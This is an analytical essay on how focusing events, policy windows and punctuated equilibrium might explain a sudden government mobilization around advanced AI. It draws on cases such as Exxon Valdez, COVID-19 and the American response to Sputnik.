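# Focusing events, policy windows and punctuated equilibrium: what would trigger a state mobilization for AI

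## State mobilization and how public policy usually changes

State AI mobilization is a government's large and rapid commitment of money, authority or personnel to building, directing or controlling advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Governments have made commitments of this size to other technologies. The United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project during the Second World War and sent astronauts to the Moon in the 1960s, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Private companies, by contrast, have led AI development, with governments as customers, funders and occasional regulators.

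Whether that arrangement lasts depends on how governments behave as well as on what AI can do. Political scientists have long tried to explain why governments that usually change policy slowly sometimes act all at once. Their three best-known accounts are focusing events, policy windows and punctuated equilibrium, all of which treat slow change as the norm.

### A scale of state action

Mobilization comes in degrees. The lowest is official attention, such as hearings, speeches and strategies, which requires little from a government besides its time. This attention has grown quickly in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses on AI at congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025, and industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%.

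Testing and access rules place greater demands on companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, along with information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in 2025, then signed a milder order in June 2026 that gave companies a voluntary 30-day pathway to show new models to federal agencies before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the result as "state access without formal state control".

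Restrictions go further because companies cannot decline them. A government may limit who uses a model, forbid its release or control the sale of the chips that run it. In 2026, for example, US officials had the AI company Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its model Fable 5.

In a funded crash programme, the state pays for the technology and sets its goal. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* names the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon programme and the Human Genome Project as the best-known examples, and argues that success takes both a goal that anyone can define and a clear path to it. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI, which was compared to the Manhattan Project. A crash programme that merited the comparison would have to raise federal spending on AI relative to private investment.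 According to Stanford HAI, the federal government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

Public ownership is at the far end of the scale, and it also comes in degrees. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating a 5% stake for US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A stake of that size gives the holder a claim on profits but little say over what a company builds, while full nationalization would give the government both profits and control. Writers disagree about what "soft nationalization" covers. R Street,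 a think tank that favours free markets, applies the phrase to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, while The Cairo Review uses it for the whole range of controls short of ownership.

The Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control over AI companies in stages. The government would first gain access to information about what the companies are doing, then require its permission for some training and releases. After that, it would bring the companies into classified work and give them priority access to chips and electricity. The article treats an outright takeover as an option for a crisis, because it would raise questions of compensation, liability, competition law and the constitution that no administration could resolve quickly. Under this forecast, the government could accumulate control through small steps, but the word mobilization fits only if a shock moves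 it through several stages at once.

### Speeding AI up or holding it back

A government's place on the scale does not show whether it is accelerating or restraining AI. Officials who test a model before release can ask for a delay or become its first users, and The Cairo Review describes US agencies doing both in mid-2026. Restrictions can also fail to achieve their aim. If Washington limits what American companies release, customers may turn to open models, particularly Chinese ones, that they consider safer from sudden intervention.

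A crash programme can restrict AI development outside the programme while adding pressure to speed it up inside. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, into a single project under its direct control. Such a project might use so much of the available computing power that nobody outside it could train a frontier model. This would in effect ban everyone else from training one, even if the government never seized a company or passed a law against training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that national projects also have an incentive to develop and deploy systems quickly, because governments think this will give them an advantage over other nations.

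It is just as unclear whether state ownership would slow AI development or speed it up. Ackerman's October 2026 opinion piece, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for the public to take over the companies as protection against a technology it likens to a weapon of mass destruction. R Street opposes nationalization in every form because it holds that central control damages competition and innovation. Both think a state owner would probably slow development. The Cairo Review offers some support for this, suggesting that a nationalized laboratory in China could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to state computing power. But a government can slow a laboratory without intending to, and one that took over a laboratory to beat a rival would be trying to go faster, even if it failed. Much therefore depends on whether officials believe they are responding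 to a competitor's lead or to a danger in the technology itself.

### Why most policy changes slowly

Political scientists call the usual pattern incrementalism, in which officials make this year's policy by slightly adjusting last year's. The classic explanation comes from Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), which uses the example of an administrator in charge of inflation policy. To choose in a fully rational way, the administrator would have to list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth how much of another, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets. Nobody has the time or knowledge for this, so a real administrator picks one main aim, such as keeping prices level, weighs it against a few others and disregards the rest. Administrators also tend to consider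 only options that differ slightly from current policy, as Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains in its account of Lindblom's method. Limiting the options this way makes the work manageable and keeps policy changes small.

Budgets offered a way to test incrementalism. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) recounts how Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky studied the budgets of US government bureaus in 1966 and found that most followed simple rules based on the previous year's amount. They also found exceptions, in which a bureau's budget briefly broke its rule or a new rule replaced the old one. The three researchers left these episodes out of their model, so incrementalism came to explain stable years well but hardly explained the exceptions.

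Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the annual inflation-adjusted percentage change in sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. A great many of the changes were tiny. Moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict, and very large ones were more common. Weible reports in *Policy Dynamics* that researchers have found the same pattern in about two dozen other countries, including China and Brazil, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to American institutions or to democracy.

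One reason for the long quiet stretches is that officials have limited attention. *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon's definition of an agenda as the list of subjects to which officials are "paying some serious attention at any given time". The list of issues on a Congress member's website is an example. A problem can be serious and widely known for years before it gets on an agenda, and when it does, it usually displaces something else. Cairney (2011) writes in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore 99 others.

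Policy subsystems handle most issues. A subsystem consists of the officials, experts and interest groups who deal with an issue while the rest of government ignores it. For example, regulators, manufacturers and farmers' groups can settle most pesticide rules among themselves, and few consumers ever hear of it. Cairney describes how the members of such a group protect their position. They present the issue as technical or dull to discourage outsiders, and they avoid taking their disputes elsewhere because a wider audience would dilute their influence. This arrangement is useful because thousands of issues can move forward at the same time, whereas Congress and the president can take up only a few. But people who largely agree on what the problem is, and who expect to bargain with one another again next year, seldom make more than small adjustments.

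Opponents can also block a change at many points. A venue is an institution with authority to decide on an issue. Smoking in restaurants, for example, can come before a city council, a state legislature or a court. A federal bill in the United States normally has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president's office, and may then have to survive the courts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that resistance was greater at later stages of policymaking than at earlier ones in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Friction is the general term for these rules, costs and limits of attention.

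In US AI policy, too, discussion far exceeds legislation. Hearings in 2025 had 102 witnesses, but Stanford HAI counts only 25 federal AI laws for the whole decade from 2016 to 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed one enacted by 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The states have been more active, but most of their proposals also fail. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

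The friction behind these figures obstructs people who want AI to move faster as well as those who want to regulate it. In July 2025 the Senate struck from a large spending bill a proposal to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years. That December Trump issued an executive order with a similar purpose. The idea had failed in the Senate but returned through the executive branch, where it needed only the president's signature, although an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's law.

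### Three accounts of sudden change

If policy usually changes through small adjustments, the large changes need an explanation. The accounts based on focusing events, policy windows and punctuated equilibrium fit together because each addresses a different part of the problem.

Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon events that reveal actual or possible harm and draw official and public attention to a problem. An oil spill or an earthquake can draw more attention in a day than years of expert reports have. Such an event does not guarantee new policy, and Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, notes that its effect depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to use it.

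Kingdon's account of policy windows describes when attention can become a decision. A window is a short period in which people can connect a problem to a ready solution while the politics are favourable. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, or if the politics become unfavourable, the window closes and the problem remains.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why policy changes in jumps. The theory attributes both stable periods and sudden changes to the same institutions. A subsystem keeps policy steady while pressure builds, until the issue reaches the president, Congress and the wider public. Newcomers who see the issue differently then force through a punctuation, a change far larger than the usual yearly adjustments.

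For AI, the question is what kind of event would make drastic state action possible, and whether one has already occurred. Drastic action means binding restrictions, a crash programme or public ownership. Governments could use any of these to speed up or slow down AI development, so evidence that a government has acted does not by itself show which it is trying to do. The strongest candidate for such an event so far is Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic withheld it from general release in 2026.

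## What counts as a focusing event

Whether Claude Mythos was a focusing event depends partly on the definition. Commentators use the term for almost any crisis, but disaster policy scholars reserve it for a much smaller set of events that excludes some that changed a great deal, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Kingdon's notion and Birkland's definition

Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book that drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. He thought that statistics alone often fail to make officials notice a problem, which then needs "a little push". Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, finds three kinds of push in Kingdon's text: a crisis or disaster; a powerful symbol that catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the cost of high-technology medicine; and a policymaker's personal experience,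 such as a relative's illness.

This list is hard to test because nobody can say when the CAT scanner became a symbol or count legislators' private experiences. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, therefore used a narrower definition. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), who include Birkland, quote it in *During Disaster* and break it into its parts. The definition sets five conditions.

A focusing event has to be sudden. An earthquake comes without warning, and a hurricane comes with a few days' notice. Experts may have expected such an event for years, but they could not have said where or when it would happen, and elected officials and general reporters were not expecting it at all.

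A focusing event also has to be relatively rare. The definition gives no threshold, but Birkland suspects that a type of event may stop working as a focusing event if it becomes frequent.

People must be able to reasonably describe the event as harmful or as revealing possible future harm. An accident that injures nobody can therefore qualify if it shows that a similar accident could cause harm.

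The harm, actual or potential, has to fall on a definable place or "community of interest", such as airline passengers. Flying is safer than driving, but an air crash kills many people at once in one place, while road deaths are scattered across the country and the year. Birkland, following Kingdon, gives this difference as the reason aviation produces more focusing events than driving.

Finally, officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Otherwise the specialists in a policy subsystem could settle the matter among themselves before outsiders took an interest.

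By 2019 Birkland wanted the field to drop the other two parts of Kingdon's notion, symbols and personal experience. He argued that people in politics make and spread symbols all the time, that personal experience is a familiar motive for policy entrepreneurs (people who invest time, money or reputation in a favoured solution), and that neither happens at an identifiable time and place. Other theories have kept a broader definition. DeLeo and colleagues note that recessions and shifts in public opinion count as "external shocks" in the advocacy coalition framework, which is used to study rival alliances within a policy area, and that work on punctuated equilibrium has included important court rulings. Scholars may therefore disagree about whether something was a focusing event only because they are using different theories.

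### Why Birkland says "potential"

All five conditions describe the event itself or how people learn of it. They don't guarantee that Congress will care, so Birkland calls an event that meets them a *potential* focusing event. He describes his theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning it explains outcomes after they have happened and cannot forecast them. He looked for effects in the two years after an event, but concedes that some fade much sooner and others take much longer to appear.

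The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers counted only the events that drew attention, the claim that focusing events draw attention would be true by definition. Counting potential events lets them include the earthquakes that Congress ignored and examine how those differed from the rest. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because Birkland chose policy areas he calls "prone to disaster", and he admits that this may amount to picking cases for their outcome.

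DeLeo and colleagues list several factors that make an event more likely to become a focusing event: its suddenness and severity, how people frame it, and the institutions that already deal with the issue. They also cite O'Donovan's finding that one-off events tend not to open opportunities for change and that experience of a problem has to accumulate first. Kingdon noticed something similar in his interviews with transport specialists, who mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after two aircraft collided over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crashed in Chicago the following year. People can dismiss a single crash as a fluke, but they start to see a trend when another follows soon after.

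### Vividness and blame

Birkland's definition does not require that a focusing event be vivid or that someone clearly be responsible for it, though popular accounts often add these conditions.

The idea of vividness comes from the study of news. Events with striking pictures and sympathetic victims satisfy journalists' norms of what is newsworthy, so Birkland expects them to get prominent coverage. That helps explain why one potential event gains more attention than another, but an event without pictures can still meet all five conditions. Vividness is also part of a related concept, the "trigger event". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes a definition of a trigger event as a shocking incident that reveals a critical social problem to the public "in a vivid way". Writers on AI risk use another word for the idea. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, for example,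 proposes that an event must be "visceral", sudden and early enough to act on to produce an effective response.

The idea that the event must be attributable comes from work on causal stories, the accounts people give of who or what caused a harm. Birkland once assumed that an event would settle much of the argument about causes. He expected officials to investigate a disaster, find the failure and correct it. He withdrew this view in a 2019 paper, largely on the evidence of two cases.

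After the Columbine High School shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and underfunded youth programmes. Congress enacted harsher penalties and more money for school security. Birkland and Regina Lawrence concluded that these measures reflected what Congress had the power to do more than any agreement about the cause. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were far larger and at first seemed simpler. The hijackers carried box cutters and sprays through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress addressed screening and cockpits, but the attacks also revived a wide range of older proposals on aviation security. Congress's most immediate major response was the USA PATRIOT Act, passed more than a year before the commission that investigated the attacks was set up. The political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

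People can disagree about the cause of even an enormous event. Birkland thinks some of this ambiguity may help, since those who disagree about the cause can still compromise on a response.

### Indicators, symbols, announcements and warning shots

An indicator is a routine measure, such as the unemployment rate or the number of reported cyberattacks, that shows whether a problem is growing or shrinking. It can push an issue onto the agenda without any single event, though usually slowly. Officials tend to see an indicator before the public does, and can often prepare while it is still rising.

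Symbols are harder to separate from events because, in Birkland's account, large events produce them. Pictures of oil-covered seabirds became symbols of a tanker spill, and Hurricane Katrina came to stand for a whole set of grievances. Once an event has become a symbol, each side can give it whatever meaning suits its proposals.

Planned announcements fall outside the definition. Birkland restricts the term to events that the main participants do not control. This excludes a protest rally, because its organizers choose the day and prepare the message. A company's scheduled product launch seems to be excluded for the same reason, although the product may reveal a danger that surprises everyone outside the company. Birkland is also hesitant to count technological change in general as a focusing event, because it can look sudden but tends to build up over time.

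The term "warning shot" causes the most confusion in discussions of AI. It means an event that demonstrates a larger danger while there is still time to respond, but writers disagree about whether anyone has to be hurt. In a definition recorded by AI Impacts, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that raises concern about worse ones. The essayist Gwern argues that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, because people would otherwise call it a disaster. Gwern adds that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what alarms one person is a minor and easily fixed bug to another. The Option Space, a newsletter, says it is unclear both what characterizes a warning shot and how one is supposed to change policy.

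Birkland's definition of a focusing event covers both actual and possible harm, so it avoids the dispute over whether harm must occur. Focusing events and warning shots overlap, but an event can be one without being the other. An earthquake can be a focusing event without pointing to anything worse than another earthquake, and staff at a laboratory might see a warning shot that the public never hears about. Both become clear only in hindsight, but for different reasons. Researchers can measure how much attention an event drew by counting hearings and news stories. Whether it was a warning shot depends on whether the larger danger was real, which those counts don't measure.

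### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

Birkland built his theory on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded each event's size, using measures such as deaths and property damage, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He then measured how much the agenda grew around it. His statistical models measured the amount of discussion but not its content, which he later regarded as a weakness. Congressional testimony partly made up for this, since it showed which groups appeared before committees and what they talked about.

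In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy area, and that they can lead interest groups to mobilize. After an event, groups often try to widen or contain the argument. These effects depend on the kind of event and on how the people who work on the issue are organized. The difference is clearest between an oil spill and a nuclear accident.

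In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled oil along a coast that Americans thought of as pristine wilderness. Oil spill legislation had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock.

The spill's damage was easy to see, and television carried pictures of it across the country as the oil spread. Birkland doubts that the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have done this, or in a harbour that was already industrial. After the spill, environmental groups testified more often and named particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided mentioning this one. This suggests that both sides thought the spill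 favoured new regulation.

Ten years before the Exxon Valdez spill, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant and some of its fuel melted. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Opponents presented it as a near-catastrophe, but the nuclear industry argued that it was a successful test of the plant's several layers of backup systems. Because the industry had a favourable story to tell, it was far more willing to testify about the accident than the oil industry later was about Exxon Valdez.

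Nuclear politics was also highly polarized by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so each side could use the accident to argue for a position it already held. Many people believe the accident destroyed the American nuclear industry, but much of the change they attribute to it came earlier. Birkland cites Baumgartner and Jones's finding that the closed group of officials who promoted nuclear power had lost control by 1974. A regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had replaced an agency whose job included promoting nuclear power.

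The two cases differ in how visible the damage was, how divided the participants were, and how much reform remained to be done, and two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. A firmer conclusion is that potential harm, which Birkland's definition includes, is easier for defenders of the status quo to dispute than visible damage such as dead seabirds.

### How long attention lasts

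An event's supporters and opponents both have limited time to act. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises quickly and then fades. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists but few people besides its victims pay attention (Simonpoli 2023). Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when the public suddenly notices the problem and is eager to solve it. People next realize what a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a post-problem stage in which it gets only occasional attention.

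A focusing event can suddenly alarm the public about a problem. Advocates of change then have to attach their proposal to the event before the alarm fades. According to Birkland, opponents have an easier task because they only need to delay action until discussion centers on the costs. He describes the National Rifle Association doing this after school shootings by warning against hasty decisions and against exploiting a tragedy for political gain.

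Downs based his cycle on his impression of environmental politics and did not test it with data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tried to test it by coding 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak. The 1940s accounted for 61% of the changes in defence, and the 1970s for 67% of those in environmental policy.

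Activity fell after a peak, but not to its old level. In five areas that Peters and Hogwood could compare, including welfare and transport, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The baseline is weak for defence and international affairs, where "before" covers only 1933 to 1939. Even so, the finding qualifies Downs's account. Public interest may fade, but by then the government may have set up an agency with a budget, staff and clients who want it to continue. DeLeo and colleagues make the same point about focusing events, citing lasting changes to aviation security after 2001.

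### COVID-19 and slow crises

Many commentators saw the COVID-19 pandemic as the perfect focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues tested that view during the pandemic. They counted how often the names of five diseases (COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine influenza and Ebola) appeared in the *Congressional Record*, which prints what members say on the floor of Congress, and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of *New York Times* stories. Their data covered 103 quarters, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They compared these counts with the number of people infected worldwide in outbreaks of these diseases, treating the large 2014 Ebola epidemic separately.

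Because the diseases differed so much in scale, the researchers measured each in standard deviations, a unit based on how much its own case numbers varied. One standard deviation was about 1.7 million cases for COVID-19, 685 for SARS and only 8 for avian influenza. The estimated effect of one such increase in COVID-19 was 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the newspaper. The paper reads these figures as rises of almost 70% and more than 300%, which understates them. The statistical model, a negative binomial regression, works on a logarithmic scale, so the multiplier is *e* raised to the power of the estimate:

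- for Congress, *e*^0.706 ≈ 2.0, or about twice as many entries;
- for the *New York Times*, *e*^3.394 ≈ 30, or about thirty times as many stories.

On the same scale, one standard deviation of SARS cases was associated with about 17% more entries in the *Congressional Record* and 37% more newspaper stories. The exact multipliers for COVID-19 are unreliable because they rest on nine months of the pandemic, but its dominance is clear. Eight more cases of avian influenza were associated with about 37% more congressional entries, which suggests that members were responding to what the virus might become.

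Despite the attention it received, COVID-19 clearly met only two of Birkland's conditions. It was relatively rare and harmful. It was not sudden, at least for American officials, because China reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, the United States found its first case on 20 January, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February. The harm was also not confined to a particular place or community, since a pandemic is global by definition.

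Officials also knew about the outbreak before the public did. Widespread coverage began only in February and March, when health officials had already been at work for weeks. The earliest dates support this less clearly, because the *New York Times* first reported the outbreak on 6 January, one day before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its emergency management system.

DeLeo and colleagues list eleven laws that Congress enacted in response to COVID-19 by the third quarter of 2020. The first, an $8.3 billion package, became law two days after it was introduced, and the $2 trillion CARES Act followed three weeks later. The researchers hesitate to call this major policy change, because the laws paid for relief and testing or relaxed existing rules, and did not try to prevent another pandemic. They suggest that Congress had little chance to learn broader lessons while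 the emergency continued and its members were working remotely. Looking for prevention measures is a reasonable way to judge whether Congress learned from the pandemic, but committing $2 trillion within a month counts as mobilization even if Congress did not understand what went wrong.

To make room for such cases, the researchers sort crises by how fast the indicators mount and how long the effects last.

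| Indicators mount | Effects last | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | Weeks to a couple of months | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention from US officials |
| Gradually | Several months to years | Avian influenza | Preparation in advance, such as changes to vaccine liability law |
| Rapidly | Weeks to a couple of months | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters | Intense attention that soon fades, with little learning |
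| Rapidly | Several months to years | COVID-19 | Several opportunities for action, with relief spending first |

The typology is a way of organizing research and is based on one study, which covers only infectious disease. Its third row does not fit well with Exxon Valdez, a sudden event that led to substantial reform of how the United States prevents and responds to oil spills.

The paper is more useful for treating indicators and focusing events as two ends of a continuum. When an indicator climbs fast enough, officials have no time to prepare, and the issue can reach the agenda much as a disaster does. For example, swine influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 each sickened and killed thousands within months. During COVID-19, DeLeo and colleagues argue, people stopped following individual cases and came to see the pandemic as a single event, marked by milestones such as 100,000 deaths.

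A drawback of the continuum is that nobody has said how fast a change must be to count as a focusing event. Birkland's five conditions at least let an observer rule something out on the day it happens. But unlike those conditions, the continuum allows for an indicator that rises slowly for years, with only specialists watching it, and then accelerates within weeks.

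## Policy windows and the American response to Sputnik

Focusing events and fast-rising indicators help explain how a problem gets officials' attention. Political scientists often explain what happens next with Kingdon's account of policy windows, called the multiple streams framework. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is a good test case for it. Within a year the United States had a new military research agency, a civilian space agency and a federal education programme.

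### The three streams

Kingdon thought that noticing problems, drawing up options and choosing among them went on separately and could happen in any order. In the textbook picture of government, they happen in sequence, with experts drawing up options for a problem that officials have noticed and the officials then choosing the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, trace Kingdon's idea to a 1972 model by Cohen, March and Olsen, who compared an organization to a garbage can into which people throw problems, solutions and choices. Kingdon adapted the model to the US federal government and grouped its elements into three streams.

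The problem stream consists of conditions that people want the government to address. Indicators, focusing events and complaints about existing programmes draw attention to these conditions. Kingdon found that even a major event seldom holds attention for long unless it confirms a worry that people already had.

The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts circulate, criticize and rewrite, often for years. Kingdon called this process "softening". The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values, and to have some chance of acceptance by the public and elected officials. Softening takes much longer than attention to a problem lasts, so people have to prepare solutions in advance, sometimes with a different problem in mind. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention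 to a problem may last only if officials know that a solution exists.

The politics stream covers the national mood, the balance of interest groups and, above all, who holds office. Officials sometimes change their minds, but often a proposal has to wait for new officials.

Policy entrepreneurs join the streams, a step Kingdon called "coupling". They might be senators, lobbyists or committee clerks. They keep a proposal ready, wait for a suitable problem or a change in politics, argue that the proposal solves the problem, and find officials who would gain by adopting it. Their argument may differ from the original reason for the proposal.

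Coupling can get a proposal onto the agenda without producing a law. Signé describes a refinement by Herweg and colleagues, who divide the process into an agenda window and a decision window. Entrepreneurs attach a proposal to a problem in the agenda window, then need to win votes and get past anyone with a veto in the decision window.

The framework is popular partly because it is flexible. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge complaints that researchers often fail to define or measure its concepts. Once a law has passed, anyone can describe it as the meeting of three streams. A harder test is whether the proposal existed before the event, and what happened to its rivals.

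### Windows that open on schedule

A summary of Kingdon's book by the Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, lists four reasons why policy windows close: people think the government has fixed the problem; they decide that the effort is going nowhere; the crisis passes or a key official leaves; or nobody can agree on a single proposal. Even a token measure can therefore close a window if people think it has fixed the problem.

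Some policy windows open without warning, as after an air crash, while others open on a known date, when a law comes up for renewal, a government prepares its budget or voters elect a new legislature. In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, Howlett (1998) identified four types of window in Kingdon's work and looked for each in Canada. He counted how often members of parliament mentioned six issues, including acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment, between 1977 and 1992. He then compared the counts with press coverage, crime and unemployment figures, and the political calendar.

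| Type of window | What opens it | What Howlett found in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Elections, budgets and other scheduled procedures | Some link for all six issues |
| Discretionary | A politician's choice to raise a matter of public concern | Infrequent; press coverage clearly led debate only on capital punishment |
| Spillover | Debate on a related issue | A strong link between Native affairs and the constitution, a weak one between acid rain and nuclear power |
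| Random | A crisis or accident | No evidence |

Howlett looked for random windows using spectral analysis, which breaks a series of counts into regular cycles. If unpredictable events had driven the debates, no cycle would have stood out. All six issues had clear cycles, and mentions of them tended to cluster in the months before an election and just after it.

This is good evidence that the calendar shapes what politicians talk about, but weaker evidence that events seldom matter. Parliament meets on a timetable, which would produce cycles in almost any count of speeches. Howlett also measured mentions, not decisions, so a single accident that led to a major law could barely show up in his data. He cautions that six issues are a small sample.

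Scheduled windows have one clear advantage for entrepreneurs, who can prepare for a known date, although everyone else can prepare too. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how people rush to attach their favourite measures to a major American bill once it looks likely to pass.

### Sputnik reaches the agenda

Sputnik was a 184-pound metal ball that harmed nobody, and many officials worried more about the rocket that had put it into orbit. Wolfensberger (2007), in *From Sputnik to the Moon*, quotes Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, telling his constituents the next day that the Soviets had a missile that could carry hydrogen bombs between continents. President Eisenhower conceded on 9 October that the rocket was powerful enough to send a warhead thousands of miles, but said problems of accuracy and re-entry remained.

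In Birkland's terms, the launch drew attention by revealing possible future harm. It also confirmed an existing worry. In November 1956, eleven months before the launch, an article in *Parents' Magazine* had warned of a "coming international brains race", according to Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis*. Wolfensberger thinks the United States would have reacted differently if an ally such as Britain had reached space first, since the same satellite would then have posed no threat.

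Two more events kept attention on the problem. On 3 November the Soviets launched a second Sputnik with a dog aboard, and on 6 December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket exploded on liftoff. Four congressional panels had opened inquiries by then. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, ran the most extensive one, which lasted until January 1958. His subcommittee blamed the American lag on low priority, too little money and rivalry between the armed services, and Johnson presented 17 recommendations.

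Eisenhower wanted a slower response. He told a NATO group that people should be neither hysterical nor complacent, and he hoped to build support for programmes that would last for years or decades instead of a "hasty or extraordinary effort". But he was a Republican facing a Democratic Congress, with midterm elections due in November 1958, and if he offered nothing, the Democrats would choose the response.

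### The education act

The National Defense Education Act of 1958 fits Kingdon's model best. Its supporters had wanted federal money for education long before Sputnik. According to the United States Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*, the Senate had passed education funding bills in three Congresses, but they died in the House. Representative Carl Elliott, an Alabama Democrat, had entered Congress in 1949 hoping to create scholarships for students who could not afford college. Mary Allen Jolley, who worked for him, told WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that they were already holding hearings on education when Sputnik was launched and that he recognized his chance.

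The decisive idea came from Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, who wrote to its chairman, Lister Hill, on the day of the launch. The Senate's oral history page *Stewart E. McClure* recounts that he suggested presenting a pending education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances. Hill and Elliott took the advice and put "National Defense" in the bill's title, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

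McClure's memo is a plain example of coupling. He connected an old proposal to a new problem, so members who had resisted federal aid to education could now vote for it as a national security measure. The satellite did not reveal that poor students could not pay for college, and no new research linked student loans to rockets. The national security label also had a drawback, because students who took the loans had to sign loyalty oaths.

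The act authorized roughly $1 billion over four years. Much of the money went to student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

### NASA and ARPA

The route to a civilian space agency was less direct, because several proposals competed for the same policy window. Senators Albert Gore and Clinton Anderson wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to run the space programme, while Senators Hubert Humphrey and Estes Kefauver preferred a new Department of Science and Technology. Eisenhower at first wanted the Defense Department to keep the whole programme. He told Republican leaders on 4 February 1958 that the only practical use in sight was a reconnaissance satellite, and that a separate agency would duplicate work.

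Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, and Vice President Nixon argued for civilian control of the space program, for the sake of both science and world opinion. Eisenhower reluctantly let Killian draw up a plan. A month later, Killian proposed converting the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) into the National Aeronautics and Space Administration, whose head would report to the president. NACA's general counsel, Paul Dembling, did much of the drafting, according to an oral history that NASA published. Killian circulated the final draft on 27 March and gave other agencies, including the Pentagon, almost no time to object.

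The bill then entered what Herweg would call a decision window. The House wanted tight limits on the military's role in space. The Senate, under Johnson, wanted to leave military projects to the Pentagon and to put a powerful seven-member policy board over the whole effort. Killian feared that the board would come between NASA's director and the president. Eisenhower and Johnson settled the dispute at a private dinner on 7 July. Eisenhower accepted the board on condition that the president chair it, and Johnson obtained three seats for people outside the government. Both houses approved the bill by voice vote nine days later.

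By then public attention had mostly faded, as Wolfensberger notes and much as Downs's cycle predicts. But the window stayed open because the president, the majority leaders and new space committees in both houses were committed to passing legislation. The Soviet launch of another satellite in May, weighing about a ton and a half, also helped keep it open.

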